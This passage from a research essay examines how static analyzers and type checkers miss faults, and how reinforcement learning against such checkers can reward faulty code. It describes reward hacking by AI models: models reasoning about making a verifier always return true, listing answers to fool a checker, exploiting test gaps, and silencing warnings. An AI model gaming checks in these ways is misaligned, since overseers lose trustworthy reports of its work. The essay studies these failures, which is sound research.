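Positions start at zero, so the last element is at `length - 1` and the comparison keeps every read inside the list. If somebody changes `<` to `<=`, a call with `position` equal to `length` reads memory just past the end. The compiler reports nothing, and the unsafe block itself hasn't changed. Calling code that contains no unsafe code, even in another project, can now cause undefined behaviour by passing an ordinary number.

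Unsafe code is harder to review when it relies on stored data. Rust's growable list type records its capacity, the number of elements that fit in the memory it has reserved. In the guide's example, a method adds one to this number without reserving more memory. The method uses only safe Rust, but afterwards the list's unsafe code may write outside the list's memory. A reviewer of the unsafe code therefore has to read every function that can change the capacity. Rust lets programmers limit this work by making such data private, so that only functions in the same module can access it.

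A change that adds no unsafe code can still break memory safety if the module already contains some, because a mistake in the module's safe code can make an operation in an unsafe block go wrong. The textbook tells programmers that any memory error must be within an unsafe block, which is true of the operation that goes wrong but not always of the mistake that caused it.

Even without `unsafe`, Rust rules out only memory errors and a few related faults. Its official guide lists leaking memory, deadlocking, and deleting the production database as things Rust considers "safe".

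### Accidental faults in type systems

The gaps described so far are intentional, but a type system can also accept a faulty program because its designers made a mistake. Tate's *Java is Unsound* uses Java's arrays to explain the difference. Java's type checker accepts a program that treats an array of text as an array of general objects and then tries to store a number in it. Java's designers allowed this because the same flexibility is useful elsewhere. To handle the bad cases, they made the Java runtime check an object's type whenever a program stores it in an array, and stop the program if the type is wrong.

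Amin and Tate (2016), in *Java and Scala's Type Systems are Unsound*, described an unintended fault in Java and the related language Scala. They wrote short, valid programs in both languages that can treat a value of any type as a value of any other type without an explicit conversion. Both languages had contained the fault since 2004.

It results from combining features that are each reasonable on their own. When checking certain code that works for many types, the checker assumes that if a value of some type exists, then particular relationships between types must hold. This is correct for real objects, but both languages also allow `null`, which represents a missing object, as a value of every object type, even a type that no real object could have. The checker can therefore rely on relationships that don't hold.

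Researchers had proved versions of Java's type system sound several times. Tate writes that the proofs were correct but covered simplified versions of Java that left out `null`. Somebody had found the Scala fault in 2008, but developers put off fixing it and nobody noticed its wider importance.

The fault did little damage in Java because compiled programs contain extra type checks, which exist for compatibility with code from before 2004. The example programs therefore stop with an error before they can corrupt memory. Tate attributes this to luck. If Java's history had been slightly different, the fault could have let an attacker run arbitrary code.

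Some programmers objected that nobody would ever write such a program. Tate replied that soundness is a security guarantee, so it matters whether a malicious programmer could write one. This is a good argument for fixing the fault. For everyday code, the opt-outs built into a language probably matter far more, because a writer who just wants to suppress a type error can type `any` and doesn't need a flaw that experts overlooked for twelve years. Accidental flaws are harder to notice, though, because no keyword marks them.

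### Why programmers suppress warnings

Programmers can also suppress warnings from bug-finding tools. The Java tool FindBugs and its successor, SpotBugs, let them do this with an annotation in the code or a separate filter file that lists warnings to leave out. In *Quieting the Static*, Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis (2023) studied why programmers suppress warnings, examining 1,425 open-source Java projects that use either tool. They found filter files with suppressions in 168 projects and annotations in 91.

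Most filter entries apply to one class or one method, but about one in eight covers an entire project. A project-wide entry nearly disables the check, because it changes what the tool reports throughout the project without any marker next to the affected code.

Two of the researchers read the code behind 368 filter entries and 340 annotations and assigned a reason to each:

| Reason | Filter files | Annotations |
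|---|---|---|
| The tool was wrong about the code (false positive) | 5% | 4% |
| The warning was right, but the programmer left the problem in place | 27% | 34% |
| The warning matched the code, but no change was needed | 68% | 61% |

False positives are surprisingly rare here, given that suppression exists largely to deal with them, but this is partly because of how they are defined. The last row includes many cases in which the tool matched a pattern correctly but the warning depended on something untrue about the surrounding code. For example, SpotBugs warns when a class defines its own equality test without a matching hash code (a number that some collections use to find objects), and for some classes this doesn't matter. If a false positive is any reported fault that isn't real, many of these cases belong in the first row. Counting all of them would raise that row to about 45 percent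 for filter files and 38 percent for annotations. Those figures are probably too high, because the group also includes warnings that weren't worth the effort to fix. Most of the other cases in the last row involved test code or files that the tool had no reason to examine.

The second row is more worrying, because around three in ten suppressions hid a correct warning. Among annotations, most of these problems would have been easy to fix. Human programmers were silencing correct warnings well before coding agents were common. The researchers judged the reasons for the suppressions by reading the code and did not interview the programmers, but the two readers agreed on 84 percent of the filter entries and 91 percent of the annotations before discussing them.

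### What escape hatches are for

A language without escape hatches would be worse for most users. The first reason the Rust textbook gives for `unsafe` is false positives. The compiler rejects some valid programs, such as `split_at_mut`, and programmers need a way to write them anyway.

No analysis of the code can determine what data another program will send, so the programmer has to connect that data to a type. A careful programmer declares the value as `unknown` and tests it at runtime, but the checker also accepts a type assertion, which hurried programmers use instead.

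Programmers also opt out of checks to make code faster. The function that fetches a list element needs only one comparison, so a second, automatic one would be wasted work. Rust programs also have to communicate with hardware and C libraries, where the compiler's rules don't apply. Program verifiers similarly accept some assumptions without proof.

An escape hatch is not by itself evidence of a fault. *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle, 2026) cites an earlier comparison of TypeScript projects in which those with less `any` had better code quality. This correlation doesn't show that `any` lowers quality, because careful teams may both write better code and use `any` less. The same caution applies to the paper's own finding that coding agents add `any` more often than people do.

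To judge an escape hatch, a reviewer has to find out what the programmer is claiming about the code and what supports that claim. Rust programmers conventionally write a comment beginning with SAFETY to explain why an unsafe operation is valid. The compiler does not check that the explanation is true.

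## Why might optimization push code into unchecked regions?

The argument that optimization makes an analyzer's gaps more dangerous rests on two assumptions: that the analyzer misses some faults, and that some procedure keeps or rewards programs the analyzer doesn't flag. The model doesn't have to know anything about the analyzer.

### Filtering removes the faults the tool can find

In an invented example, a model writes 1,000 programs. Of these, 500 are correct and get no warnings, 450 contain a fault that the analyzer reports, and 50 contain a fault that it misses. A developer discards every program with a warning.

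That leaves 550 programs, 50 of them faulty, so filtering has cut the share of faulty programs from 50 percent to 9.1 percent. This is a big improvement and a good reason to use the filter. But the analyzer missed one fault in ten before filtering, and now it misses every fault that remains. If the developer runs it again on the 550 programs, it will report nothing, as it would if 500 of them were faulty, so its results no longer show how many faulty programs are left.

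A developer can easily overlook this. Suppose earlier tests on ordinary code showed that the analyzer finds 90 percent of faults. A developer who knows that figure and sees 550 clean reports might conclude that almost no faults are left, which would be reasonable for unfiltered code.

The filter raises the share of faulty programs that fall in a gap without moving any program into one. If most of the missed faults involve reflection, there are as many faulty programs with reflection as before, but they now make up most of the faulty programs that remain.

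### The same result from reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, developers often add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so that the model keeps its other abilities while it learns to earn the reward. If training finds the best possible balance between reward and penalty, a known formula gives the outcome. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use it to work out which outputs survive training. For any program *y*:

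```
new(y) = old(y) × exp(R(y) / β) / Z
```

Here old(*y*) is the probability that the starting model writes *y*, new(*y*) is the probability after training, and R(*y*) is the reward. The number β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing the formula for a program *a* by the formula for a program *b* removes Z:

```
new(a) / new(b) = old(a) / old(b) × exp((R(a) − R(b)) / β)
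```

If *a* is correct and *b* contains a missed fault, the analyzer reports nothing on either, so they earn the same reward. The exponent is zero, the last factor is 1, and the ratio between the two programs stays where it was. In the invented example, correct programs outnumber missed faults ten to one, and they would still do so after training. With a reward of 1 for a clean report and 0 for a warning, the formula gives these results:

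| | Correct | Faulty, reported | Faulty, missed | Share of faults the analyzer misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 45% | 5% | 10% |
| Strong penalty (β = 1) | 69.9% | 23.1% | 7.0% | 23% |
| Medium penalty (β = 0.5) | 81.8% | 10.0% | 8.2% | 45% |
| Weak penalty (β = 0.1) | 90.9% | under 0.01% | 9.1% | nearly 100% |

The last row is what the filter produced. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) proves that this holds for pass-or-fail rewards in general. As the penalty approaches zero, the best outcome approaches the starting model with all failing outputs removed. Ideal training therefore does not favor missed faults over correct code.

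### When missed faults take over

The fixed ratio is reassuring only where the starting model writes correct code much more often than code with faults the analyzer misses. On a hard task, the model might write a correct program 0.1 percent of the time and a program with a missed fault 5 percent of the time. About 98 percent of the programs that pass would then be faulty. That is slightly better than the 99.9 percent that were faulty before, but nearly all the reward on this task would go to faulty code.

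False positives can have a similar effect. Suppose the analyzer in the first example also raises a false alarm on nine out of ten correct programs. Correct programs that pass now make up 5 percent of the model's output, the same as missed faults. Half of the surviving code is faulty, as it was before selection. If the analyzer raised more false alarms, selection would increase the faulty share.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) reduce this to a single number, the share of correct programs that pass minus the share of faulty programs that pass. The number is 0.9 in the first example and 0 in the version with false alarms. They predict that reinforcement learning improves a model when the number is above zero and makes it worse when the number is below zero. When they trained a small model on Python tasks with deliberately corrupted rewards, the effect of training switched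 from improvement to harm where they had predicted.

According to the same analysis, a score of 0.9 should let training eliminate faulty code altogether, only more slowly than with a perfect checker. The invented example ends with 9.1 percent because it is not based on Rad and colleagues' assumption that errors are random. If every faulty program had a one-in-ten chance of passing each time, faulty programs would receive an average reward of 0.1 and correct ones would receive 1, so training would steadily favour the correct ones. But an analyzer normally gives the same program the same result every time, so a program with a missed fault receives the full reward whenever the model writes it.

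Small differences in reward can also be a problem. Some tools produce a graded score, and a correct program may lose a fraction of a point to a false alarm. GX-Chen and colleagues consider two outputs that the starting model is equally likely to write. With β at 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the higher-reward output more than 10^43 times as likely as the other. By the same formula, if the starting model is ten times as likely to write one output, a reward difference of 0.0023 in favor of the other makes them equally likely.

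The formula also assumes that the model can learn any mixture of programs, which real models can't. Dymetman argues that when a model can't learn the ideal mixture, training with a weak penalty favours whatever achievable behaviour passes most often, even if it is narrow and far from that mixture.

In a second invented example, a model writes 90 percent of its programs in a plain style and 10 percent in a style that the analyzer can't follow, perhaps with heavy use of reflection. In both styles, 40 percent of the programs are faulty. The analyzer reports every fault in the plain style and none in the other. Removing the programs it flags would lower the faulty share of the output from 40 to 6 percent, but raise the second style's share from 10 to 16 percent.

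Now suppose the model can't distinguish its faulty plain programs from its correct ones, so it can't learn to avoid the faults. Plain programs pass 60 percent of the time and programs in the second style always pass, so the model can raise its reward only by changing style. If the penalty is weak enough, optimization will push nearly all of its code into the second style, and so into the analyzer's gap. Then 40 percent of its programs are still faulty, but the analyzer reports almost none of them.

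Optimization can push code into unchecked regions only if the starting model already writes such code at least occasionally. In Rad and colleagues' analysis, training can't create an approach that the starting model never tries. This limit offers little protection when the approach is an everyday language feature.

### Who is the attacker?

Security engineers use "attack surface" for all the places where an attacker could get at a system. An analyzer's gaps fit that description, but the term implies an attacker, and the examples so far involve only an optimizer with no intent. Like natural selection, the optimizer amplifies whatever passes. Several training experiments on flawed checkers support this account, although their results differ on how far the amplification goes.

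A model might also deliberately exploit a check that it knows is weak. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes OpenAI models that wrote in their reasoning during training about making a verification function always return true. It also cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which 72 percent of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale. Thaman took this to suggest that models often present an exploit as legitimate problem-solving, so a stated rationale doesn't always mean that the model considered the solution a cheat. These findings are good evidence that some models reason about fooling tests, but they don't show that the models know where a static analyzer's gaps are.

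The attacker could instead be an outsider who gets the model to write harmful code that the analyzer passes, for instance by planting examples in the model's training data or instructions in a file it reads. Human attackers already write such code, as the Scylla malware for Android shows. The training experiments on flawed checkers involve no outsider, so they are not evidence for or against this risk.

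The danger a gap poses depends on whether it is exploited deliberately. An optimizer without intent finds the gaps that the model's ordinary code happens to reach, so the analyzer's miss rate on that code is a useful starting point for estimating the danger. A deliberate attacker needs only one gap, which can be one that ordinary code rarely reaches.

### How often do test suites reward wrong code?

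Most of the evidence on flawed checkers concerns test suites, which also miss faults. When a wrong program passes, researchers who study rewards call it a false positive, because passing is the positive result. For an analyzer, the same event is a false negative, because the positive result is finding a fault.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how easily a wrong program can pass a task's tests, using 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which a model fixes real bugs in open-source software. Rajan had language models write patches meant to pass the tests without fixing the bug, then ran each passing patch alongside the official fix. A task counted as hackable if a passing patch behaved differently from the fix.

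With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 22.4 percent of the tasks were hackable. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, the average over three runs was 57.8 percent. The tests were the same, so the share of hackable tasks depends on the attacker. The attackers had also seen part of the official fix, which a model in training would not see. When Rajan withheld it from Sonnet 5.5, the figure fell to 32 percent. Some of the patches that differed from the fix may also be valid alternatives. A stricter standard counts only patches that differ from the fix on an input mentioned in the bug report, and Sonnet 5.5 produced such patches on 21.8 percent of tasks.

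Those patches came from models that were asked to cheat. Rajan also examined 873 patches from the data used to train an open coding agent, whose developers had kept only patches that passed the tests. Of these, 19.4 percent gave a different answer from the official fix on a case that the task described, and a language model judged 6.9 percent of the 873 to be wrong fixes. The share judged wrong was 5.4 percent for a second training set and 2.3 percent for a sample from a third. No person checked these judgments, and two other model reviews put the 6.9 percent figure anywhere from 6.4 to 10.5 percent.

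These are real counterparts of the 9.1 percent in the invented example. A few of the wrong patches look like deliberate cheating, such as one that recognized the tests' random numbers and looked up stored answers, but most of those in the third set were incomplete fixes or broke something else. Rajan makes no claim about how training on such data affects a model.

### Does training make it worse?

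Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested this directly and preregistered the main comparisons, committing to the hypotheses and analysis before seeing the data. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short Python problems from the MBPP benchmark. The reward came from the benchmark's original tests, about three per problem, in one version of the training, and from about a hundred extra tests per problem in the other. Everything else was the same, and Zhang ran each version five times for 400 training steps.

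The weak tests did little measurable harm to the model. On 292 problems that it hadn't trained on, its success rate was 0.20 percentage points lower than with the extra tests, and the results rule out a difference of more than 0.75 points with 95 percent confidence. On the training problems, however, the weak tests gave 8.37 points more reward, with no matching gain in ability. As in the invented example, the checker helped improve the code but made it look better than it was.

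Training also didn't increase the share of wrong programs among those that earned a reward. The share was 14.5 percent in the first quarter of training and 15.2 percent in the last, a difference well within the noise. Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models, then ran both for 800 steps, and again found no increase, although a modest one could have gone undetected in one model's longer runs.

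The wrong programs were concentrated on certain problems. Before training, Zhang drew 16 solutions per problem from the starting model and counted the leaks, meaning solutions that passed the weak tests but failed the extra ones. These counts predicted fairly accurately where wrong programs would later earn rewards, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On problems with leaks, 45.9 percent of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1 percent on the others. On the leakiest problems, the figure was 94.6 percent in groups where some attempts passed and others didn't, close to the 98 percent in the hard task example.

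Zhang concludes that training selected errors the models were already making and did not teach them new ones. Zhang sampled the untrained models and found that 9 of 11 recurring errors were at least as common in their programs that passed the weak tests as they were after training. The training method helps explain this. The model wrote eight programs per problem, and training reinforced those that scored above the group's average, treating a wrong program that passed the tests exactly like a correct one. There was no penalty for drifting from the starting model, so the fixed-ratio formula did not guarantee that training would only select existing errors.

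Zhang reviewed all 2,821 wrongly rewarded programs from the main experiment and confirmed an error in 48 percent of them. Many of the others failed because the extra tests were themselves flawed. The selection explanation comes from analyses that Zhang did not preregister, and it covers only small models and short problems.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) found that wrong answers increased during training. The study used logic puzzles in which a model reads descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and has to state a rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". A simple checker tests only whether the answer sorts the given trains correctly, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name instead of finding a rule. A stricter checker renames the trains first, so that a list of names fails but a real rule still works.

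The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, one with each checker. In the run with the simple checker, the scores from both checkers rose together until about step 250. Then the simple checker's score kept climbing while the stricter one's levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. The gap stayed near zero in the run with the stricter checker. This is direct evidence that a flaw in a checker can cause a model to learn a shortcut, though it comes from only one run per checker.

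They also gave 1,000 puzzles to existing models. GPT-5 nano used the shortcut 368 times and the larger GPT-5 only 4 times. More than 90% of the shortcuts were on the harder half of the puzzles, which fits the argument that missed faults come to dominate where correct solutions are rare. The models that the researchers believed lacked this kind of training never used the shortcut. Neither did two models that had it, the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 3, but a later version of the larger one, with more reinforcement learning, used it 13 times.

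The contrast with Zhang's result may come from the kind of error involved. Listing the trains works on every puzzle, so each success teaches the model something useful for the next. Each wrong Python program in Zhang's experiment exploited a missing test for one problem, and learning it did not help with other problems. The studies also differed in model size and task type, and neither tested this explanation.

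Models don't always learn general exploits readily. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploitable checker, plus a secure checker for comparison. Although the problem descriptions contained hints about the exploits, Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to use them very slowly unless the researchers told them to look for exploits. The gap between the exploitable and secure checkers' scores grew about five times more slowly than the reward, and many of the apparent hacks were accidental bugs that weak tests had missed.

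The researchers then trained models on examples of 13 types of exploit and tested them on the other 13. A Qwen model and one from OpenAI's open GPT-OSS family were about equally able to find exploits but differed in how readily they used them. When asked to find exploits, both succeeded about 35 percent of the time. Without being asked, the GPT-OSS model used exploits in about 25 percent of cases and the Qwen model in fewer than 5 percent.

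When a model learns to trigger a checker's error, the damage depends on what else it learns. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two small models on arithmetic with checkers that accepted any answer containing a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the models put it at the start of mostly sound reasoning, and their accuracy improved, but not as much as with an accurate checker. When the word was "python", they wrote imitation computer code with made-up results, and their accuracy fell to nearly zero.

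In another experiment, the checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. Halving the accepted range, so that it covered only answers too high or only answers too low, reduced errors at the start of training but led to worse results. Egashira and colleagues name static analyzers among the checkers with such systematic errors. If the finding carries over to analyzers, a developer can't tell from an analyzer's miss rate alone how well it will work as a source of reward.

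### What carries over to static analyzers?

An analyzer's gaps often resemble Helff's shortcut more than Zhang's missing tests, because the same analyzer checks every program, while each programming problem has its own tests. If the analyzer ignores reflection, a habit of using reflection that avoids warnings on one task will also avoid them on the next, which makes the habit easier to learn. Narrower gaps, such as an incorrect model of one library function, may behave more like the leaks that Zhang studied.

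On the other hand, a clean analyzer report is too easy to earn on its own. An empty program has no type errors or injection flaws, so a developer usually has to combine the analyzer with tests or some other check that the program does its job. Tests run the code, including any part that uses reflection or `any`, and a program that crashes on the first test loses the test reward even if its report is clean. The faults most likely to survive both checks are those that ordinary tests don't trigger, which include many security flaws.

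*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) warns that using static analysis as a reward for secure code can favour superficial rewrites that silence a warning but leave the code exploitable. How often this happens, and whether such rewrites become more common during training as Helff's shortcut did, depends on the analyzer and the model, so researchers have to test it by training models against real analyzers.

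## What happened when models were trained with static analyzers as the reward?

Most developers who train code models by reinforcement learning base the reward on tests. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, reviewed more than 50 papers from 2018 to 2025 and recommend using the results of running the code as the main source of reward wherever possible. A few groups have nevertheless used the output of compilers, type checkers and security analyzers in the reward.

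### A compiler as the reward

*Tuning Models of Code with Compiler-Generated Reinforcement Learning Feedback* (Jain, Adiole et al., 2023) introduced RLCF, a method intended to stop models from making basic mistakes such as using a variable before giving it a value. The model writes a complete Java program, and a compiler checks it. If the compiler finds an error, the procedure cuts the program off at that point and gives a reward of −1 there, so the penalty falls on the code at or just before the mistake.

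The researchers added a check beyond compilation because "many ridiculous programs compile". A model could "cheat", they wrote, by ending the program immediately. If a program compiled, a second model received it alongside an example solution and had to guess which was which. The reward was higher when the two were harder to tell apart. A further term penalized drift from the starting model.

After this training, more of the models' programs compiled, ran and gave the right output on tests, and some models matched others two to eight times their size. These gains were measured with tests, so they don't depend on the compiler's analysis. The second model discourages strange-looking code, but a program with a fault that the compiler misses can look ordinary.

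### Data-flow detectors and mypy

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) presented a much more ambitious version at NeurIPS in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*. Their method, REAL, uses two kinds of analyzer. For security, they wrote detectors for 18 types of weakness. Most of the detectors follow untrusted data through the program, like the injection checkers described earlier. For maintainability, they used mypy and counted missing type annotations as errors.

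The reward combines the analyzer with tests:

```
reward = α × quality + (1 − α) × function
```

Here quality is 1 if the analyzer reports nothing and 0 otherwise, and function is the share of tests the program passes. Yao and colleagues averaged the two, so α is one half. A program that fails every test but has no reported issues therefore earns 0.5, the same as one that passes every test but has a reported issue. A program that doesn't run gets −1.

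They trained three sizes of the model Qwen2.5-Coder, with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, on three sets of Python tasks. SecCodePLT+ covers many kinds of security weakness, SafeSQL covers database queries, and APPS+ consists of algorithm problems checked with mypy. For the largest model, each cell below gives the percentage of programs that passed their tests, the percentage without findings, and the percentage that managed both:

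| Reward in training | SecCodePLT+ | SafeSQL | APPS+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 30 / 39 / 11 | 65 / 88 / 59 | 59 / 16 / 11 |
| Tests only | 78 / 35 / 29 | 87 / 6 / 4 | 67 / 15 / 12 |
| Analyzer only | 34 / 84 / 29 | 64 / 100 / 64 | 56 / 94 / 54 |
| Both (REAL) | 76 / 83 / 62 | 86 / 100 / 86 | 67 / 92 / 62 |

The tests-only row is a good argument for putting an analyzer into the reward. On SafeSQL, training on tests alone cut the share of clean programs from 88 to 6 percent. The model learned to write programs that retrieved the right data but, by the detector's measure, rarely protected the database.

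Rewarding quality alone led to a different failure in early experiments on another set of tasks, where the model learned to produce empty programs or only comments, which contain nothing for an analyzer to flag. On the final benchmarks, the drop in working programs depended on the model's size. When mypy provided the only reward, 99.8 percent of the smallest model's APPS+ programs were clean, but the share that worked fell from 20 to 4 percent. The largest model's share fell by less than three percentage points.

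*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) uses a trained model instead of an analyzer to look for weaknesses. Empty code would pass that check too, so the method adds rewards for staying close in length and structure to what the code-writing model produced before training. Like the tests in REAL, these rewards stop a model from being rewarded for code that does nothing. They help little with faults that the checker misses, because a program with such a fault can still perform its task and have a normal length and structure.

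### The same detectors gave the grades

Yao and colleagues tested their models on new tasks but graded security and maintainability with the same analyzers that had supplied the reward. The scores in the table would look just as good if training had replaced faults the analyzers detect with faults they miss. Training against an analyzer tends to produce a perfect score, like the one for SafeSQL, whether or not any injection flaws remain.

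The paper contains some evidence that the improvement was real, though it is only one example. It follows the smallest model's answer to a SafeSQL task through training. At first the model pasted user input directly into the text of the query. Later it passed the input to the database separately, so that the database would treat it only as data. This is the standard defence against SQL injection, and it prevents the attack as well as removing the analyzer's warning.

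Yao and colleagues also compared their detectors with safety tests as the source of the security reward. On SecCodePLT+, 83 percent of the largest model's programs were clean when it was trained with the detectors, against 47 percent with the safety tests. This comparison favours the detectors because they were also used for the grading. Training with the detectors also led to more programs passing the functional tests, 76 percent against 63, and that result doesn't depend on the detectors' grading.

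Another baseline, in which models were trained to imitate safe solutions from the dataset, raises doubts about the detectors' accuracy. On SecCodePLT+, 87 percent of the largest model's programs worked but only 51 percent were clean, and the clean share was almost identical for the two smaller models. The models may have copied the solutions' logic without their safeguards. The detectors may also raise false alarms on many safe solutions, in which case some of REAL's advantage comes from teaching models to avoid code that triggers these particular detectors.

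False alarms were partly a design choice. Yao and colleagues wanted their detectors to be closer to sound than most security tools, so that the reward would lead models to write code that is easier to reason about. For example, the detectors use a cautious definition of a safeguard. A model gets more reward for writing plain code if the detector reports any code it can't analyze, whereas obscure code passes under soundy tools because they ignore what they can't analyze.

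REAL's detectors still rely on rules of thumb and don't cover every type of weakness. The experiment also provides little evidence about the largest gaps in whole-program analyzers. Its programs were mostly short and self-contained, which let the researchers use a fairly simple analysis. Such programs have little need for plug-ins, framework callbacks or native code.

### A quality score that can outweigh the tests

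Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, used a graded score instead of a simple pass or fail. Their library runs pylint, Bandit, mypy and several other tools, adds checks of its own, and gives each finding a weight for its severity: 0.5 for information, 1 for low, 2.5 for medium, 5 for high and 10 for critical. If W is the sum of these weights, then:

```
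quality = 1 / (1 + W)
reward  = 0.2 × format + 0.3 × correctness + 0.5 × quality
```

Format is 1 when the answer is a single, properly marked block of code, and correctness is the share of tests passed. Because quality has the largest weight, a useless program can earn more than a working one:

| Program, properly formatted | Reward |
|---|---|
| Passes every test, no findings | 1.00 |
| Passes every test, one low-severity finding | 0.75 |
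| Fails every test, no findings | 0.70 |
| Passes every test, one medium-severity finding | 0.64 |
| Passes every test, one high-severity finding | 0.58 |

Removing the last high-severity finding from a program raises its reward by 0.42, but removing one of five raises it by less than 0.005. The model gains just as much if that last finding is a false positive, which it can remove by rewriting sound code or, if the tool honours suppressions, by suppressing the warning.

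The training method makes this imbalance matter more on hard problems. As in Zhang's experiment, it compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If every attempt fails every test, the correctness term is zero for all of them, so only format and quality distinguish them, and the model learns to write tidier code that still fails. Even small differences in quality can have a strong effect, because the method also divides by the spread of rewards within the group.

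Robeyns and Aitchison trained three small models on 200 Python problems that another model had written for the purpose. For comparison, they trained the same models without the quality term. The scores on unseen problems were:

| Model | Quality, without → with the term | Correctness, without → with the term |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766 → 0.878 | 0.567 → 0.690 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 → 0.894 | 0.601 → 0.609 |
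| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 → 0.864 | 0.305 → 0.217 |

Two of the three models lost no correctness under the lopsided reward, probably because a model that can pass the tests and avoid findings gets the most reward by doing both. One of them, Qwen, improved considerably. But OLMo, the weakest model, lost more than a quarter of its correctness while its quality score rose. This is the expected result for a model that rarely passes the tests, given how the reward is calculated. The paper nevertheless concludes that correctness did not suffer.

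The models trained with the quality term also wrote shorter code on average. That may be an improvement, but the formula adds up findings without dividing by the length of the program, so a shorter program tends to score better even if it is no better written.

### What human graders can see

Robeyns and Aitchison knew that a model might exploit their score, so they checked for this with human experts. The experts saw pairs of solutions to the same problem, one from the Qwen model trained with the quality term and one from the model trained without it. They picked the one "of higher quality" without knowing which was which. They preferred the solution from the model trained with the quality term in 78.6 percent of 159 comparisons (95 percent confidence interval: 71.6 to 84.3 percent).

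This is good evidence that the score measured something programmers value. It also makes crude exploits unlikely, since an expert would hardly prefer an empty program or one full of suppression comments. In one published pair, the preferred kind of solution omits an unused import, adds type annotations and handles an empty list at the start, all of which a reader can see.

Readers often miss hidden faults. An injection flaw behind a reflective call, or a sanitizer that removes the wrong characters, looks like ordinary code, and readers who were told to choose the better snippet weren't asked to search for such faults. Even when people look for them, they often disagree, as the two experts in Lunghi and colleagues' study did. Annotations and tidy structure might also make readers trust code more than they should. The human check is therefore evidence against visible exploits but provides almost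 no evidence about hidden faults.

It also covered only Qwen, the model whose correctness had improved most. Nobody compared OLMo's programs, where tidiness seems most likely to conflict with correctness.

### Pylint alone, graded by tests

The 2026 comparison by Ouyang and colleagues graded all four models with tests, which avoids the problem of using the same tool to train and grade a model. The static checking reward came from pylint, which looks for likely errors and poor style in Python code.

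With this reward alone, scores rose in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark. Unlike Yao and colleagues' early models, these evidently did not start writing empty programs, even though the reward included no test results. The difference might be due to the length of training, how the reward treats trivial answers, or the influence of the starting model.

Qwen2.5-Coder accounted for three of the five losses. Its success rate fell from 88.4 to 85.4 percent on the benchmark HumanEval, and from 84.1 to 78.7 percent on HumanEval+, which adds tests for unusual inputs. Both scores rose when tests supplied the reward instead. On MBPP, another benchmark with a stricter version, training with pylint as the reward raised Qwen's score from 82.5 to 86.2 percent on the ordinary tests but lowered its score from 70.9 to 69.8 percent on the stricter ones.

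One explanation is that training with pylint as the reward removed obvious errors but left, or added, subtle ones that only unusual inputs reveal. The gap between the two versions of MBPP widened for all four models, which fits this explanation, but for two of them it widened by a point or less. HumanEval has 164 problems, so Qwen's loss there amounts to five problems on the ordinary tests and nine on the stricter ones. These differences are too small to establish a pattern.

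A weaker check, which required only valid syntax, did more damage. It lowered the HumanEval score of a model called DiffuCoder from 65.2 to 49.4 percent, and lowered its scores on every other benchmark too. Ouyang and colleagues suspect reward hacking, because that reward is narrow and easy to earn. With pylint's reward, the same model improved on four out of five benchmarks.

Developers can also use an analyzer to reward particular parts of a program. *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards* (2026) uses Ruff, a tool similar to pylint, as one of several components of a reward for individual tokens, the small pieces of text that a model writes one at a time. This gives the model more precise feedback than one number for the whole program, but the model still gets no penalty for a fault that Ruff misses.

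### Bandit and the code it could not read

In *SecureCodeRL*, Sijwali and Saha (2026) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model with Bandit's findings as 40 percent of the reward. The other 60 percent was for working code, with partial credit for programs that had valid syntax, ran without crashing or printed something. They tested four versions of the model on 20 programming problems each, and Bandit reported nothing on any of the programs, including those from the version trained without reinforcement learning.

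Every version got a perfect score, so the evaluation can't show whether Bandit's reward had any effect. A clean report may also mean little, because Bandit has to parse a program before it can apply its rules, so invalid code raises no warnings. Depending on the version, between 40 and 85 percent of the programs weren't valid Python.

The same thing probably happened in a larger benchmark that Sijwali and Saha ran earlier. StarCoder2 had a better security score than DeepSeek's model, with 99.7 percent of its programs clean compared with 96.3 percent, even though it wrote valid Python only 20 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for DeepSeek's model.

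Sijwali and Saha also counted risky patterns with a much simpler method, text matching. This count rose in the version that had learned to write the most valid code, while Bandit's stayed at zero. They attribute the rise to longer and more varied programs triggering crude rules, which is plausible. With 20 problems and no published figures for the second count, readers cannot tell whether any of the extra matches were real weaknesses.

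Their use of Bandit also shows that optimization needn't push code towards every hard-to-analyze feature. Bandit warns about any use of Python's `eval` it finds, without analyzing what the evaluated text will do. A model that used `eval` would lose reward and should learn to avoid it. Yao and colleagues likewise included a detector for untrusted text that reaches `eval`. The worrying features are those that a tool neither follows nor warns about.

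### Independent tests of a detector-trained model

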